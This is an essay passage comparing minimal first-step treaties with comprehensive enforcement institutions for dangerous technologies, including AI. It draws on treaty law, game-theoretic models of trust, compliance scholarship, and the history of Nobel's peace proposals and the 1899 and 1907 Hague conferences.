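# Minimal first-step treaties and comprehensive institutions: in what order should states make agreements on dangerous technologies?

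## What it means to start small or to start with an institution

States that fear a technology, or what other states will do with it, can begin to cooperate in two ways. They can make one narrow promise to each other and hope that further agreements follow. Or they can first create a court, agency or authority with the power to enforce a full settlement, and then make promises that rely on it. Diplomats have argued over which should come first since at least the 1890s, and the argument has returned with artificial intelligence.

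In August 1928 fifteen governments signed the *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928), known as the Kellogg–Briand Pact. In its two substantive sentences, the parties renounce war as an instrument of national policy and agree to settle all disputes among themselves only by peaceful means. The pact created no court or inspectorate. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, presented a much more comprehensive proposal. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) called for a world authority that would own or manage every atomic plant dangerous to world security, inspect and license the rest, control the world's uranium and thorium, and hold the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. States would agree on penalties beforehand, and no great power could veto them.

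The pact is a minimal first-step treaty. Such a treaty has one or a few narrow obligations and little or no institutional machinery, and its supporters expect to build on it later. Baruch's authority would have been a comprehensive institution, which is a court, agency or authority with standing powers to judge, inspect, license or enforce from the outset.

Both camps can favour gradual change, but they disagree about how much states must settle before anyone takes the first step. In the resolution that created the commission, the UN General Assembly told it to work by separate stages, each of which would build the confidence needed for the next. This reasoning supports starting with small steps. Baruch's plan also had stages, but it put a charter before them. States would first agree, in comprehensive terms, on what the authority could do, and the charter would then set out the stages in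 which its powers took effect.

### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, however, negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to show that they intend no binding obligation, although some declarations are binding.

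Where a treaty requires ratification, a state consents to be bound by its terms when it ratifies, not when it signs. Signing obliges it only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. The interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs, and can be long. "The World and Japan" Database's *Kellogg-Briand Pact 1928* (1928) lists signature on 27 August 1928, ratification on 27 June 1929 and deposit of the ratification in Washington on 24 July 1929 (the last two dates are evidently Japan's). A state that did not sign can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. A state may attach a reservation when it joins, which excludes or alters a clause for that state alone, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation contradicts the treaty's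 purpose.

The treaty must also enter into force. Many multilateral treaties take effect only after a fixed number of states have consented, and some also require the consent of particular kinds of state. These conditions protect a government from being bound while its rivals are not, but they also allow a few holdouts to keep the treaty from taking effect. Once it is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith and may not use domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. States that have not joined have no obligations under the treaty unless they agree to them.

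A party can withdraw only in the ways that the treaty or the Vienna Convention allows. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a party must leave the whole treaty, not just the clauses it dislikes. So a government that comes to resent one part of a comprehensive settlement may have to abandon all of it, whereas a government with four small treaties can leave one and stay in the others.

A sunset clause ends an obligation on a fixed date unless the parties renew it, so the obligation can lapse without anyone withdrawing. Time limits of some kind are common. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) studies a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations, and its opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that the typical agreement in the sample has a finite duration.

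### Scope, depth and machinery

A treaty may be called "minimal" because it covers little, demands little of its members, or sets up few institutions. These properties are separate, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

A treaty's scope is the range of conduct it covers. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their ownership, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its account of early nuclear diplomacy. An AI treaty could set its scope with a compute threshold, a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Or it could cover only superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That treaty would need careful wording, because the US government has used "super intelligence" since September 2026 for advanced AI in general, and a treaty that used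 the term this way would cover much more.

Depth is how far an agreement makes a state depart from what it would have done without it. The definition follows Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996). *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* introduced it in response to some scholars' conclusion that penalties hardly matter, since states mostly keep their treaties, even treaties with no penalties. The paper compares this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do harm. She finds that orchestras with 75 percent fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes at concerts than others, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not noticed that the orchestras now play easier pieces. The paper argues that most treaties are also undemanding, so a clean record of compliance may show only that governments promised what they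 already meant to do.

The same commitment can also be shallow for one state and deep for another. A promise not to attack requires little change from a government that is content with its borders and a great deal from one that is planning a conquest. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, observes that states are less likely to join an agreement when their own commitments under it are especially deep. If so, depth tends to reduce breadth (the number of states that take part), and the states that stay out may be the ones whose conduct worried the others.

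A treaty's machinery is whatever it sets up to run the agreement: meetings, reports, inspectors, judges, penalties. Some of it is for verification, which means checking that other parties keep the agreement, and some settles disputes or responds to violations. *The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, uses "delegation" for a closely related property, giving authority to third parties, and separates it from how binding and how precise the rules are. Many treaties have almost no machinery. About half of the agreements that Koremenos sampled have no provision for settling disputes, and among environmental agreements more than two thirds have none. Enforcement does not always need an agency that can use force. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) describe how members of a community can enforce rules by denying a violator the benefits of cooperation.

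The Kellogg–Briand Pact combines the three properties in an unusual way. It has one basic obligation and sets up no institution, but its scope extends to every dispute among the parties. It demanded more of some signatories than of others.

Short pledges differ even more in what they demand. The Kellogg–Briand Pact is a non-aggression pledge, a promise not to attack first. A no-first-use pledge is a promise not to be the first to use a particular weapon, and on its own it leaves a state free to build the weapon, store it and retaliate with it. A collective-security pledge is a promise to act together against any state that attacks another. Its whole text could be one sentence: "Each party will go to war against any state that attacks another party." That treaty would be shorter than the Kellogg–Briand Pact and have just as little machinery, yet it would be about as deep a commitment as a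 state can make. A government that ratified it would be agreeing to send soldiers to fight over a border that may mean nothing to its own people, at a time that an aggressor chooses. Parties can soften the pledge, for example by promising only economic sanctions or by leaving each state to judge what help to give.

Diplomats have names for a few common combinations. A framework convention sets aims and a meeting procedure but leaves binding limits to later agreements, so it may have wide scope but almost no depth. A protocol is a later agreement under a framework convention that adds specific obligations, as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 did for the ozone convention of 1985. The Geneva Protocol, despite its name, is a free-standing treaty. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or a notice of missile tests, lowers the risk that one side misreads the other but does not limit any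 weapon or technology.

Depth and machinery are separate, but they tend to occur together. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reports a review of fifty environmental agreements. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten referred to a specific sanction, a sanctioning procedure, fines or enforcement in domestic law. The correlation between depth and strength of enforcement was 0.74. Downs infers that states demand enforcement before they accept deep obligations. He may be right, but the correlation alone is not enough to establish it. He and his colleagues scored depth by how much each agreement had changed behaviour, so an agreement might have scored as deep because its enforcement worked. Advocates of institutions would welcome either explanation, but only the first concerns what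 states insist on before they sign.

### The two positions

The case for starting small has three premises.

1. States will accept only a little now.
2. A promise that states keep makes the next promise easier.
3. If states wait for the full design, they have nothing in place while they wait.

States should therefore take the narrow promise that they can get today and build on it.

The practice of international law gives some support to the premise about what states will accept. Raustiala cites the lawyer Oscar Schachter, who observed in 1977 that states may be able to reach non-binding agreements when binding treaties are out of reach. The fullest theory of how one promise eases the next comes from scholars whom Downs calls transformationalists. They hold that governments which deliberate together and share information come to want more cooperation than they did at first. They therefore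 advise admitting nearly every state, keeping the first obligations soft, requiring near-unanimity for decisions, and handling lapses by negotiation instead of punishment. Some add that strong enforcement at the start does harm, because it scares states away and turns discussions into disputes. Stephan raises a related worry in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, citing some evidence from studies of contracts between individuals that outside coercion can crowd out the parties' own reasons to keep a bargain. Governments may not behave like individuals in this respect.

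The case for starting with an institution also has three premises.

1. A promise that nobody can check or enforce fails when it matters.
2. A weak first step uses up political will that a stronger step needed.
3. The technology advances while states move from one small step to the next.

States should therefore settle the powers of the institution first, even if those powers take effect gradually.

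On unchecked promises, Baruch told the commission that "simple renunciation", without guarantees of security, had failed before and that nobody would have faith in it alone. Downs and his co-authors argue more carefully that light enforcement is adequate for shallow agreements, but that there is very little evidence it would be adequate for deep ones. On political will, Downs replies to the transformationalists that collective deliberation often leads nowhere and has opportunity costs. That gives the premise some support, but it does not show that a weak treaty makes a strong one less likely.

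When Baruch said "The bomb does not wait upon debate", he was arguing against a veto over punishment. He warned that a state might seize a plant and have a bomb within twelve months, perhaps sooner, while other governments were still discussing what to do. His warning supports quick enforcement once a system exists, but it does not by itself show that states should build the whole system before they promise anything.

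Some of these premises are compatible. States may accept only a weak promise, and a weak promise may be worthless, in which case neither order works. The speed of a technology does not obviously favour either side. When a technology develops quickly, waiting years for a charter is risky, but spending those years on a hotline and a statement of principles is just as risky. The two sides disagree most plainly about how a first agreement affects the chances of a second. One side thinks it builds support for further agreements, and the other thinks it relieves the pressure to make them. This is a factual disagreement, so the historical record is relevant to it.

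### Four questions for each case

A useful reading of the record has to ask the same things of every case.

1. What did the first step require states to do? If it required only what they would have done anyway, their compliance tells us little about whether small promises build trust.
2. Did a second step follow? A treaty that its makers called a beginning may turn out to be the end.
3. What caused the second step? One treaty can come after another without owing anything to it. Downs argues that governments change their preferences much more often because new technology has altered the costs than because they have talked, and a war or a change of government could have the same effect.
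4. What happened in the meantime? States may build, test or use the weapon for decades between a first promise and an effective limit. They may also do so while their diplomats negotiate over an institution that never opens.

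## Why starting small can build trust, and when it cannot

People who favour small first steps usually say that these steps build trust, which can mean several things. A state may learn from a first agreement that its partner keeps promises. It may make a concession on its own and see whether the partner reciprocates. Officials who run a modest joint project may find that it works badly without a larger one. These mechanisms need different conditions, and a first step that starts one may do nothing for the others.

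### Learning whether a partner keeps its word

Suppose two states would both gain from an agreement, but neither knows whether the other means to keep it. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (Kydd 2007) studies this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. States that mistrust each other enough may start a war now for fear of being attacked later. The book's case studies include European cooperation and Germany between 1945 and 1955, and the end of the Cold War.

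In an earlier article, Kydd (2000) examines how one state can reassure another. Promises do little, because a government that plans to cheat can make the same ones as a government that does not. A state can instead send a costly signal, an act that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to copy. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. If both kinds of state would take the same risk, taking it does not show which kind a state is.

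Kydd applies the model to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A government that wanted peace could accept the loss of those divisions, but one that planned to invade Western Europe would have needed them. Either kind of government could have agreed to a new telephone line between the two capitals while giving up almost nothing.

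### An illustration in two steps

The following example uses invented numbers. State A is honest and wants a deal with state B, but it is not sure that B is honest. For each unit at stake, both sides gain 1 if the deal is kept. If B cheats, A loses 3 and B gains 2. Without a deal, both get nothing. An honest B always keeps its deals, while a dishonest B does whatever benefits it more. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being honest.

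If the two states make one full deal, A's expected payoff is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3. This is negative unless *p* is at least 0.75, so A needs to be at least 75% sure of B.

Now suppose they split the deal, putting a tenth of the stakes in the first step and the rest in the second. A will take the second step only if B keeps its first promise. A hopes to find out whether B is honest at a tenth of the risk. But a dishonest B knows the plan too. If it cheats at once, it gets 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and there is no second step. If it keeps the first promise and cheats on the second, it gets 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.9. It therefore keeps the first promise, as an honest B would, so A learns nothing from the first step. A must still be 75% sure that B is honest before the second step is worth taking.

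A larger first step would be a better test. Let *s* be the share of the stakes in the first step. A dishonest B gets 2*s* by cheating at once, and *s* + 2(1 − *s*), or 2 − *s*, by waiting to cheat until later. So B cheats at once only if *s* is at least two thirds. If the first step is exactly that size, and B cheats at once when both options are equally good, A can lose at most 2. A then needs *p* − 2(1 − *p*) to be at least zero, so the trust it requires falls from 75% to 67%.

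That is a real gain, but A gets it only if the first step contains most of the agreement. The result is similar with other payoffs. If cheating gives B *g* per unit, where *g* is more than 1, the first step must be at least *g*/(2*g* − 1) of the whole, which is always more than half.

Inspection helps A more in this example. Suppose inspectors would discover cheating early enough to cut A's loss from 3 to 1, while B's gain stays the same. A then needs to be only 50% sure before it makes one full deal without a first step. If A combines inspection with a first step of two thirds, it needs to be only 40% sure. The two approaches are compatible, but the states have to agree on the inspectors before A can rely on them.

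The results depend on several assumptions. There are only two steps, and B knows that the second will follow if it complies with the first. B does not mind waiting. A always notices when B cheats, and the only penalty is that cooperation ends. If B doubted that the second step would follow, it would have less reason to comply with the first. But when the first step is a tenth of the whole, a dishonest B cheats at once only if it thinks the chance of a second step is one in eighteen or lower. A could create that much doubt only by nearly always stopping after the first step, and then A would almost never reach the second step with an honest partner either.

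A first step that requires no sacrifice does not test whether a state can be trusted, because a state with bad intentions can accept a hotline or a statement of principles, comply perfectly and wait. The hotline may still prevent a war that neither side wants, which is a good reason to install one. But ten years of answered calls are very weak evidence that either side would keep a promise that required a sacrifice.

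### Stakes that rise over time

Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* gives a more hopeful result. It models a long-term partnership in which neither partner knows whether the other is trustworthy. The partners set the stakes together, and over time each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. Watson looks for the most efficient equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that neither partner has a reason to abandon and that no other such pattern improves on for everyone. The partners generally start small in these equilibria and let the stakes grow, and untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at the start.

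In the two-step example, by contrast, A's pessimism could rule out any deal, partly because the relationship was so short. If cooperation can continue for decades, A can make the first stake tiny compared with what it would eventually gain from an honest partner, so trying is worth the risk even if A is very suspicious. The partners can also raise the stakes slowly enough that an impatient cheat gains little by waiting for higher stakes. Waiting was so attractive in the two-step example because the stakes jumped ninefold after one kept promise.

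Governments may find it hard to keep to a path of gradually rising stakes. Watson notes that the quick separation of partners contrasts with the result under a strict condition on renegotiation, which he had studied in earlier work. Governments renegotiate constantly, and the success of a small treaty would make them want to move faster than planned. They also do not fully control the stakes, because improvements in a technology may make cheating on an old agreement far more valuable. And some risks cannot be divided into small steps. If a single surprise attack could decide a war, a state has no smaller version of that risk on which to test its rival.

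### Concessions without a treaty

A state can also begin without any agreement. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side makes a conciliatory move on its own initiative and invites the other to respond. Osgood described the result as an arms race in reverse. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* explains that each move should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the security of the state that makes it, but large enough to matter. If the other side reciprocates, later moves carry more risk, and Osgood advised spreading them across different fields.

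President John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center, and took a conciliatory initiative of his own in 1963, the year of the partial test ban. The Center gives a partly psychological explanation of why such a move might work. Mistrust had distorted how each government saw the other's actions and proposals, so the two could not pursue even their shared interests. An unrequested concession is harder to dismiss as a trick than an offer in a negotiation, where each side expects the other to bargain.

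However, an untrustworthy state could also make a concession that is easy to reverse and never endangered it, so on Kydd's account such a concession should reassure nobody. Osgood's rule that the risk should grow is a partial answer, because later concessions can be risky enough that an untrustworthy state would be unlikely to make them, even if the first is not. GRIT is therefore most persuasive as a way of reaching these more informative concessions, and it fails if the exchange stops before then.

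Starting small also fails if one side does not want an agreement. Evangelista's *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* tests GRIT and a simpler strategy of returning like for like on the Soviet–American talks of the mid-1950s. By May 1955 the two governments were close on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, yet the talks failed. Evangelista concludes from declassified American documents that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time. The two sides were therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating but each is tempted to cheat. Strategies of reciprocity are designed to overcome that temptation, so they are little help when a government prefers no treaty to the one proposed.

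Even where concessions and treaties followed one another, it is hard to tell which caused which. *Gorbachev and GRIT*, a RAND Corporation paper, has as its subtitle the question of whether arms control in the late 1980s succeeded because of Gorbachev's unilateral actions or in spite of them. The Soviet Union was also short of money and changing its political system, and either of these could have led to both the concessions and the treaties.

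### Practical cooperation that spreads

The mechanisms so far all concern whether states believe each other. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar, thought states could make progress without settling that question. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), he argued that governments should create separate agencies for practical jobs such as running railways, shipping and aviation, each with the powers its job required, rather than begin with a world constitution. He thought that as people came to depend on these services, war between the states that shared them would become less and less practical. This approach is called functionalism.

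The American political scientist Ernst Haas turned the idea into a testable theory. *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) examined the European Coal and Steel Community, which six states founded by treaty in 1951. Haas followed political parties, trade unions and business associations, and found that several that had opposed the community or cared little about it came to support further integration once they saw what they could gain. He called the process spillover. A common market in coal and steel works poorly while each country sets its own transport rates and taxes, so the people who run it and profit from it press governments to integrate those areas too. In 1957 the same six states signed treaties for a general common market and a joint atomic energy community.

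Spillover depends on a first project that creates work for the next one and on organised groups that want that work done, not on a test of honesty. A coal market had both. A promise not to use a weapon creates no further work, because governments only have to refrain from using it, and no organised group pushes for more, because no industry loses money if the promise goes no further.

Advocates of small treaties tend to leave out that the European Coal and Steel Community, though narrow in scope, had a court and an executive, the High Authority, which could issue binding decisions and fine companies. It was a comprehensive institution for two industries, so its success is evidence for starting with a narrow subject, but much weaker evidence for starting without strong institutions. Integration also did not spread smoothly into security. The six member governments signed a treaty for a European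 army in 1952, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954. By the 1970s, Haas himself thought theories of regional integration were becoming obsolete.

### What a good record of compliance can prove

If every party keeps a small treaty, its supporters will want to cite that record when they propose a larger agreement. The main objection is that a record of keeping easy promises is a poor guide to whether states will keep hard ones. It comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), the paper that compared shallow treaties to easy music.

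A model of two states supports this. Without a treaty, each would set its tariffs at 100 percent, and the treaty cuts both tariffs by the same amount. As the cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and only the prospect that the other state will raise its own tariffs for a time in response deters cheating. For a 5 percent cut, the threat of two periods of higher tariffs is enough. Even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs and interest rate (5 percent), but the pattern implies that two states could keep a 5 percent treaty for fifty years with hardly any means of enforcement and learn almost nothing about whether a 30 percent treaty would hold.

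The paper then examines actual treaties, starting with the arms agreements that the United States has made since 1945, many of which were shallow. The interim agreement of 1972 on strategic arms froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. Its successor, SALT II, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Later agreements made deep cuts without strong enforcement, which seems to contradict the paper's argument. The paper argues that the Soviet political system was disappearing at the time, so nobody can tell how much the treaties themselves changed.

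Trade provides a better test because its rules became stricter over several decades. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced the GATT system in the 1990s, adopts rulings and approves retaliation unless all its members object. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without this change. Their view is plausible and supports the link between depth and enforcement. But trade is also a case of a weak agreement growing into a strong one, with enforcement and obligations developing together over nearly fifty years.

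A plan to protect the Mediterranean Sea, by contrast, was a joint first step that did not lead governments to take a harder one. Negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and they provided no way to enforce the limits that remained. Downs and colleagues call the plan an embarrassing failure and report that pollution had increased.

Their most instructive case is oil pollution from tankers. A 1954 international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but it had little success for more than twenty years, and shipowners became no more willing to obey it over that time. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water. Ports could bar or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which would cost its operator some $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. This second step worked because negotiators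 had made violations easier for inspectors to detect and more expensive for shipowners.

The paper offers these cases as counterexamples to the opposing school and does not claim that they are typical. It calls that school managerial because the school treats broken promises as problems to manage, not offences to punish. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) had set out the managerial position three years earlier. It traces most violations to vague treaty language, to governments that lack the capacity to do what they promised, and to social or economic changes outside anyone's control. If that is right, penalties do not address the main causes of violations, and clearer rules, a good procedure for disputes, and technical and financial help would do more.

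*On Compliance* presents an argument about how treaties work, illustrated with examples, and its authors doubt that anyone could measure the general level of compliance. It predates the 1996 critique but contains the beginnings of a reply. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests, so it is unsurprising that they usually want to keep them, and this does not count against the managerial school. This describes existing treaties fairly, but it helps little with a future treaty that some parties would prefer to break.

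Chayes and Chayes's stronger argument is about transparency. They say that a high probability of discovery deters a would-be violator even without sanctions, because it reduces the expected gain (quoted in Downs and colleagues). This makes sense when a violator gains only if the cheating stays secret, as with a hidden weapons programme that rivals would match once they knew of it, but less so when the violator gains immediately and openly. The tanker case involved both transparency and sanctions, since ports could easily check the new equipment and could also detain the ship.

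### A few willing states, or everyone

The 1996 paper left unanswered whether states must sometimes choose between tackling a problem aggressively and including as many countries as possible. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom returned to the question in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), which examines the standards for admitting states to an agreement and the order and speed in which they join. Using a formal model of voting, they conclude that large organisations that begin with few members will tend to become deeper than those that begin with many.

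Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, gives a simplified version of the reasoning. Eleven states are ranked from the one that wants the strictest limit on pollution to the one that wants the loosest, and the members vote on a single limit for all of them. If all eleven take part, the sixth state's preferred limit wins because that state is in the middle. If only the five strictest take part, the third state's much stricter limit wins. The founders can then admit other states as they become willing to accept strict rules. This is a different way to start small, with few members but deep obligations from the first day.

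Gilligan objects that the conclusion depends on giving every member the same limit. Many treaties let limits differ, and then a reluctant state need not weaken the others' promises. He shows this with a bargaining model in which one state proposes a separate limit for each member. He supports his argument with a proof, numerical examples and some history, but no dataset.

In one of his examples, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2. A treaty among all five cuts total pollution from 6 units to about 2.2, with the fifth state emitting 1.34. If the four keener states exclude the fifth, it still emits 2 and the total is about 3.5. Three of the four also cut less than they would in the larger treaty. The fifth state's cut would make that treaty more valuable to them, so the proposer could ask more of them in return.

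Gilligan acknowledges, however, that the fifth state would do better outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. It joins only because, in the model, nothing takes effect until every invited state accepts, but most real treaties enter into force without some of the states that matter.

His historical examples fit the argument reasonably well. The founders of the GATT invited a wide range of states, including very protectionist ones such as India, and each member could keep its own tariff levels. A single currency requires one policy for everyone, and when European governments planned theirs, they debated whether a core group should go first. A later paper on world trade, *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, notes that the trade-off might still appear as an organisation grows, even if there was none at its founding. Members of the trade system decide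 by consensus, so each new member can hold up a deeper agreement.

Gilligan's advice to include reluctant states is attractive when a treaty sets limits, such as those on missiles or emissions, because limits can differ from state to state. But a ban on biological weapons has to be the same for everyone, since few governments would give up their stocks under a treaty that let a rival keep some. Negotiators of such a ban therefore still face the original trade-off between breadth and depth.

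## Alfred Nobel's proposals and the Hague Peace Conferences

Alfred Nobel, the Swedish industrialist who invented dynamite, looked for a way to prevent wars in his last years. He developed his ideas largely in letters to Bertha von Suttner, an Austrian writer he had met in 1876 when she answered his advertisement for a secretary. Her anti-war novel *Die Waffen nieder!* (1889) made her a leader of the European peace movement. She and Nobel disagreed about what the movement should ask governments to do first.

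### A truce for one year

In the autumn of 1891 von Suttner asked Nobel for money. He replied from Paris on 31 October with a cheque for £80 and some criticism. He told her that the movement lacked a programme, not funds. Anyone who called for disarmament would look ridiculous and help nobody, he wrote, while demanding a court of arbitration at once would meet "a thousand forms of prejudice" and turn every ambitious man against the idea. He thought the movement would have to make do with "a more modest start". *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* (Peter Nobel, 2001) prints the letter in French and in translation.

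Nobel took his model from England, where, he said, legislators who doubted that a law would work passed it for only a year or two. He proposed that European governments promise, for one year, to refer any dispute among themselves to a tribunal formed for the purpose. A government that refused would have to put off all hostilities until the year was over, and he expected quarreling governments to calm down nine times out of ten during this wait. He thought that even a blustering minister would not bother to break so short a promise, and that governments would hurry to renew it. He expected Europe to drift into a long peace almost without noticing, and thought that only then would gradual disarmament be worth discussing.

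Nobel's plan included a tribunal, but governments did not have to use it. They were obliged only to wait before going to war, and that obligation had a sunset clause.

If Nobel meant the wait to end with the treaty's own year, governments that quarrelled in January would have to wait eleven months, but those that quarrelled in December would wait only a few weeks. A government that wanted a war could start the quarrel late in the year or decline to renew the treaty. The delay could help in a crisis that neither side had planned, but it offered little protection against a state that had already decided to attack.

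### A pledge to attack the aggressor

In a letter of 7 January 1893, Nobel told von Suttner that he planned to found a peace prize, and he described a new proposal. He put aside disarmament, which he thought would be slow, and compulsory arbitration. Instead, all states should pledge to act together against whichever of them attacked first. Von Suttner (1906) quotes his reasoning in her Nobel lecture, *The Evolution of the Peace Movement*. He argued that even the most brutal power would have to appeal to a court or keep quiet, and that if the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy took in every other state, peace would be safe for centuries.

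This collective-security pledge is minimal only in its wording and the institutions it needs. Nobel was now asking governments to fight for one another indefinitely, whereas in 1891 he had asked them only to wait for up to a year.

States also could not easily begin collective security on a small scale. A pledge among only three countries is an ordinary alliance, and other states may respond by forming their own. A one-year truce, by contrast, would be useful even between two countries. Someone would also have to decide who the aggressor was, since governments usually claim to be defending themselves. According to Peter Nobel, Alfred Nobel came to reject an international tribunal because carrying out its decisions would require armed forces. But his alternative also depended on armed forces, and it left each state to judge the facts for itself.

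Nobel's views shifted. In a will of 14 March 1893, two months after the letter, he asked that awards favour people who fought the prejudice against a European peace tribunal. He dropped the tribunal from his final will of November 1895, which set up a prize for work towards fraternity between nations, smaller standing armies and peace congresses. People who cite Nobel in support of small first steps are relying on one letter, and he had moved on from its proposal within fifteen months.

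### The campaign for a permanent tribunal

The peace movement kept asking for a court. Its best route to governments was the Interparliamentary Conference, a regular meeting of members of national parliaments who supported arbitration. In 1894 the British politician Philip Stanhope brought the conference a proposal from William Gladstone, who had just retired as prime minister, for a permanent international tribunal. Stanhope persuaded the conference to send a plan to governments. Von Suttner credits this campaign with the Hague Conference and its court, perhaps too much, since governments met in 1899 at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II of Russia, who was concerned chiefly with the cost of armaments.

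Nobel's warning about prejudice soon proved accurate. In January 1897 the United States and Britain signed a general arbitration treaty that made no exception for disputes over national honour. American Foreign Relations' *Arbitration Mediation and Conciliation* notes that optimists saw it as a first step towards a world tribunal. The Senate passed amendments that would have left the treaty without any real force, and in May it refused consent anyway. Party politics, dislike of Britain and fear of entangling alliances all contributed.

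Twenty-six states met at The Hague from May to July 1899. They did not agree to limit armies or military budgets, but they adopted a convention on settling disputes peacefully, which set up the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

The court consisted of a list of jurists, up to four from each state, and a small office in The Hague. Despite its name, it had no sitting judges. Two governments with a dispute could pick arbitrators from the list and use a ready-made procedure. If they agreed to arbitrate, they had to obey the award, but the court could not summon an unwilling state or enforce a decision.

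Governments did use the court. Arbitrators decided its first case, between the United States and Mexico, in 1902, and more than a dozen others followed by the summer of 1914. One in 1909 settled a quarrel between France and Germany over deserters from the French Foreign Legion that had led to talk of war. The convention also allowed for commissions of inquiry. In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for torpedo boats. Many people in Britain demanded war, but the two governments let a commission establish the facts, and Russia paid compensation.

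These cases give some support to Nobel's belief that governments calm down when they have to wait, but the sample is biased because only governments that already preferred a settlement went to The Hague.

### Why compulsory arbitration failed

In 1899 Russia proposed that states should have to arbitrate a short list of minor matters. Germany refused. Count Münster, who led its delegation, explained to his American counterpart, Andrew White, that Germany could mobilise its army faster than any other power and that arbitration would give its rivals time to catch up.

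His objection applies at least as strongly to Nobel's truce as to a court. A compulsory wait would have required little of most governments, because they had no plans that depended on speed. But it would have cancelled a military advantage that Germany had spent decades building.

At the second conference, in 1907, thirty-two states voted for a general treaty of compulsory arbitration, nine voted against and three abstained. The conference worked by near-unanimity, so Germany and the other opponents were able to block the treaty. Delegates also drafted a plan for a court with permanent judges, but they could not agree on how to choose them because the great powers wanted guaranteed seats and the smaller states insisted on equality.

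States did accept compulsory arbitration on one narrow subject, contract debts. In 1902 Germany, Britain and Italy blockaded Venezuela to collect debts. The 1907 conference banned the use of force to recover contract debts unless the debtor refused arbitration or ignored an award. States could accept this rule more easily because few expected to fight over a debt.

Pairs of states meanwhile signed their own arbitration treaties, often for five years at a time. France and Italy signed one in December 1903 and renewed it in 1908, and Britain and Italy signed one in February 1904 and renewed it in 1909. Nobel had been right that governments would renew short-term promises. But most of these treaties excluded disputes over vital interests, independence or honour, and those categories covered almost any dispute that might lead to war.

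The arbitration treaties that existed in 1914 did nothing to stop the First World War. A French columnist, quoted in the Evening Post's *Not Used in Late War* (1928), claimed that there were sixty-one of them and that nobody had used any before or during the war. He overstated his case, since Britain and the United States had relied on theirs to bring a fisheries dispute to The Hague.

Central America was the only region where states accepted a court with compulsory powers. In 1907 Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua agreed to submit all their complaints against one another to a standing court, which *The Central American Court of Justice (1907-1918)* describes as the first international court of justice in the world. When Costa Rica and El Salvador sued Nicaragua over a canal treaty it had signed with the United States, the judges ruled against Nicaragua. Nicaragua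 ignored the ruling with United States support, and the members let the court's ten-year term run out in 1918. Small neighbouring states were therefore able to create a comprehensive institution, but it could not enforce its ruling against a member backed by a powerful state.

### Bans on balloons and gas shells

The 1899 conference also produced three short declarations on weapons. One banned bullets that expand in the body. The other two concerned technologies that armies had barely begun to use, which makes them early examples of what supporters of minimal AI treaties propose.

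Russia had suggested a ban on dropping explosives from balloons in its programme for the conference. Until then, armies had used balloons only on a small scale, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. Delegates at first favoured a permanent ban. William Crozier, an American officer, persuaded them to limit it to five years, arguing that future aircraft might be accurate enough to shorten wars.

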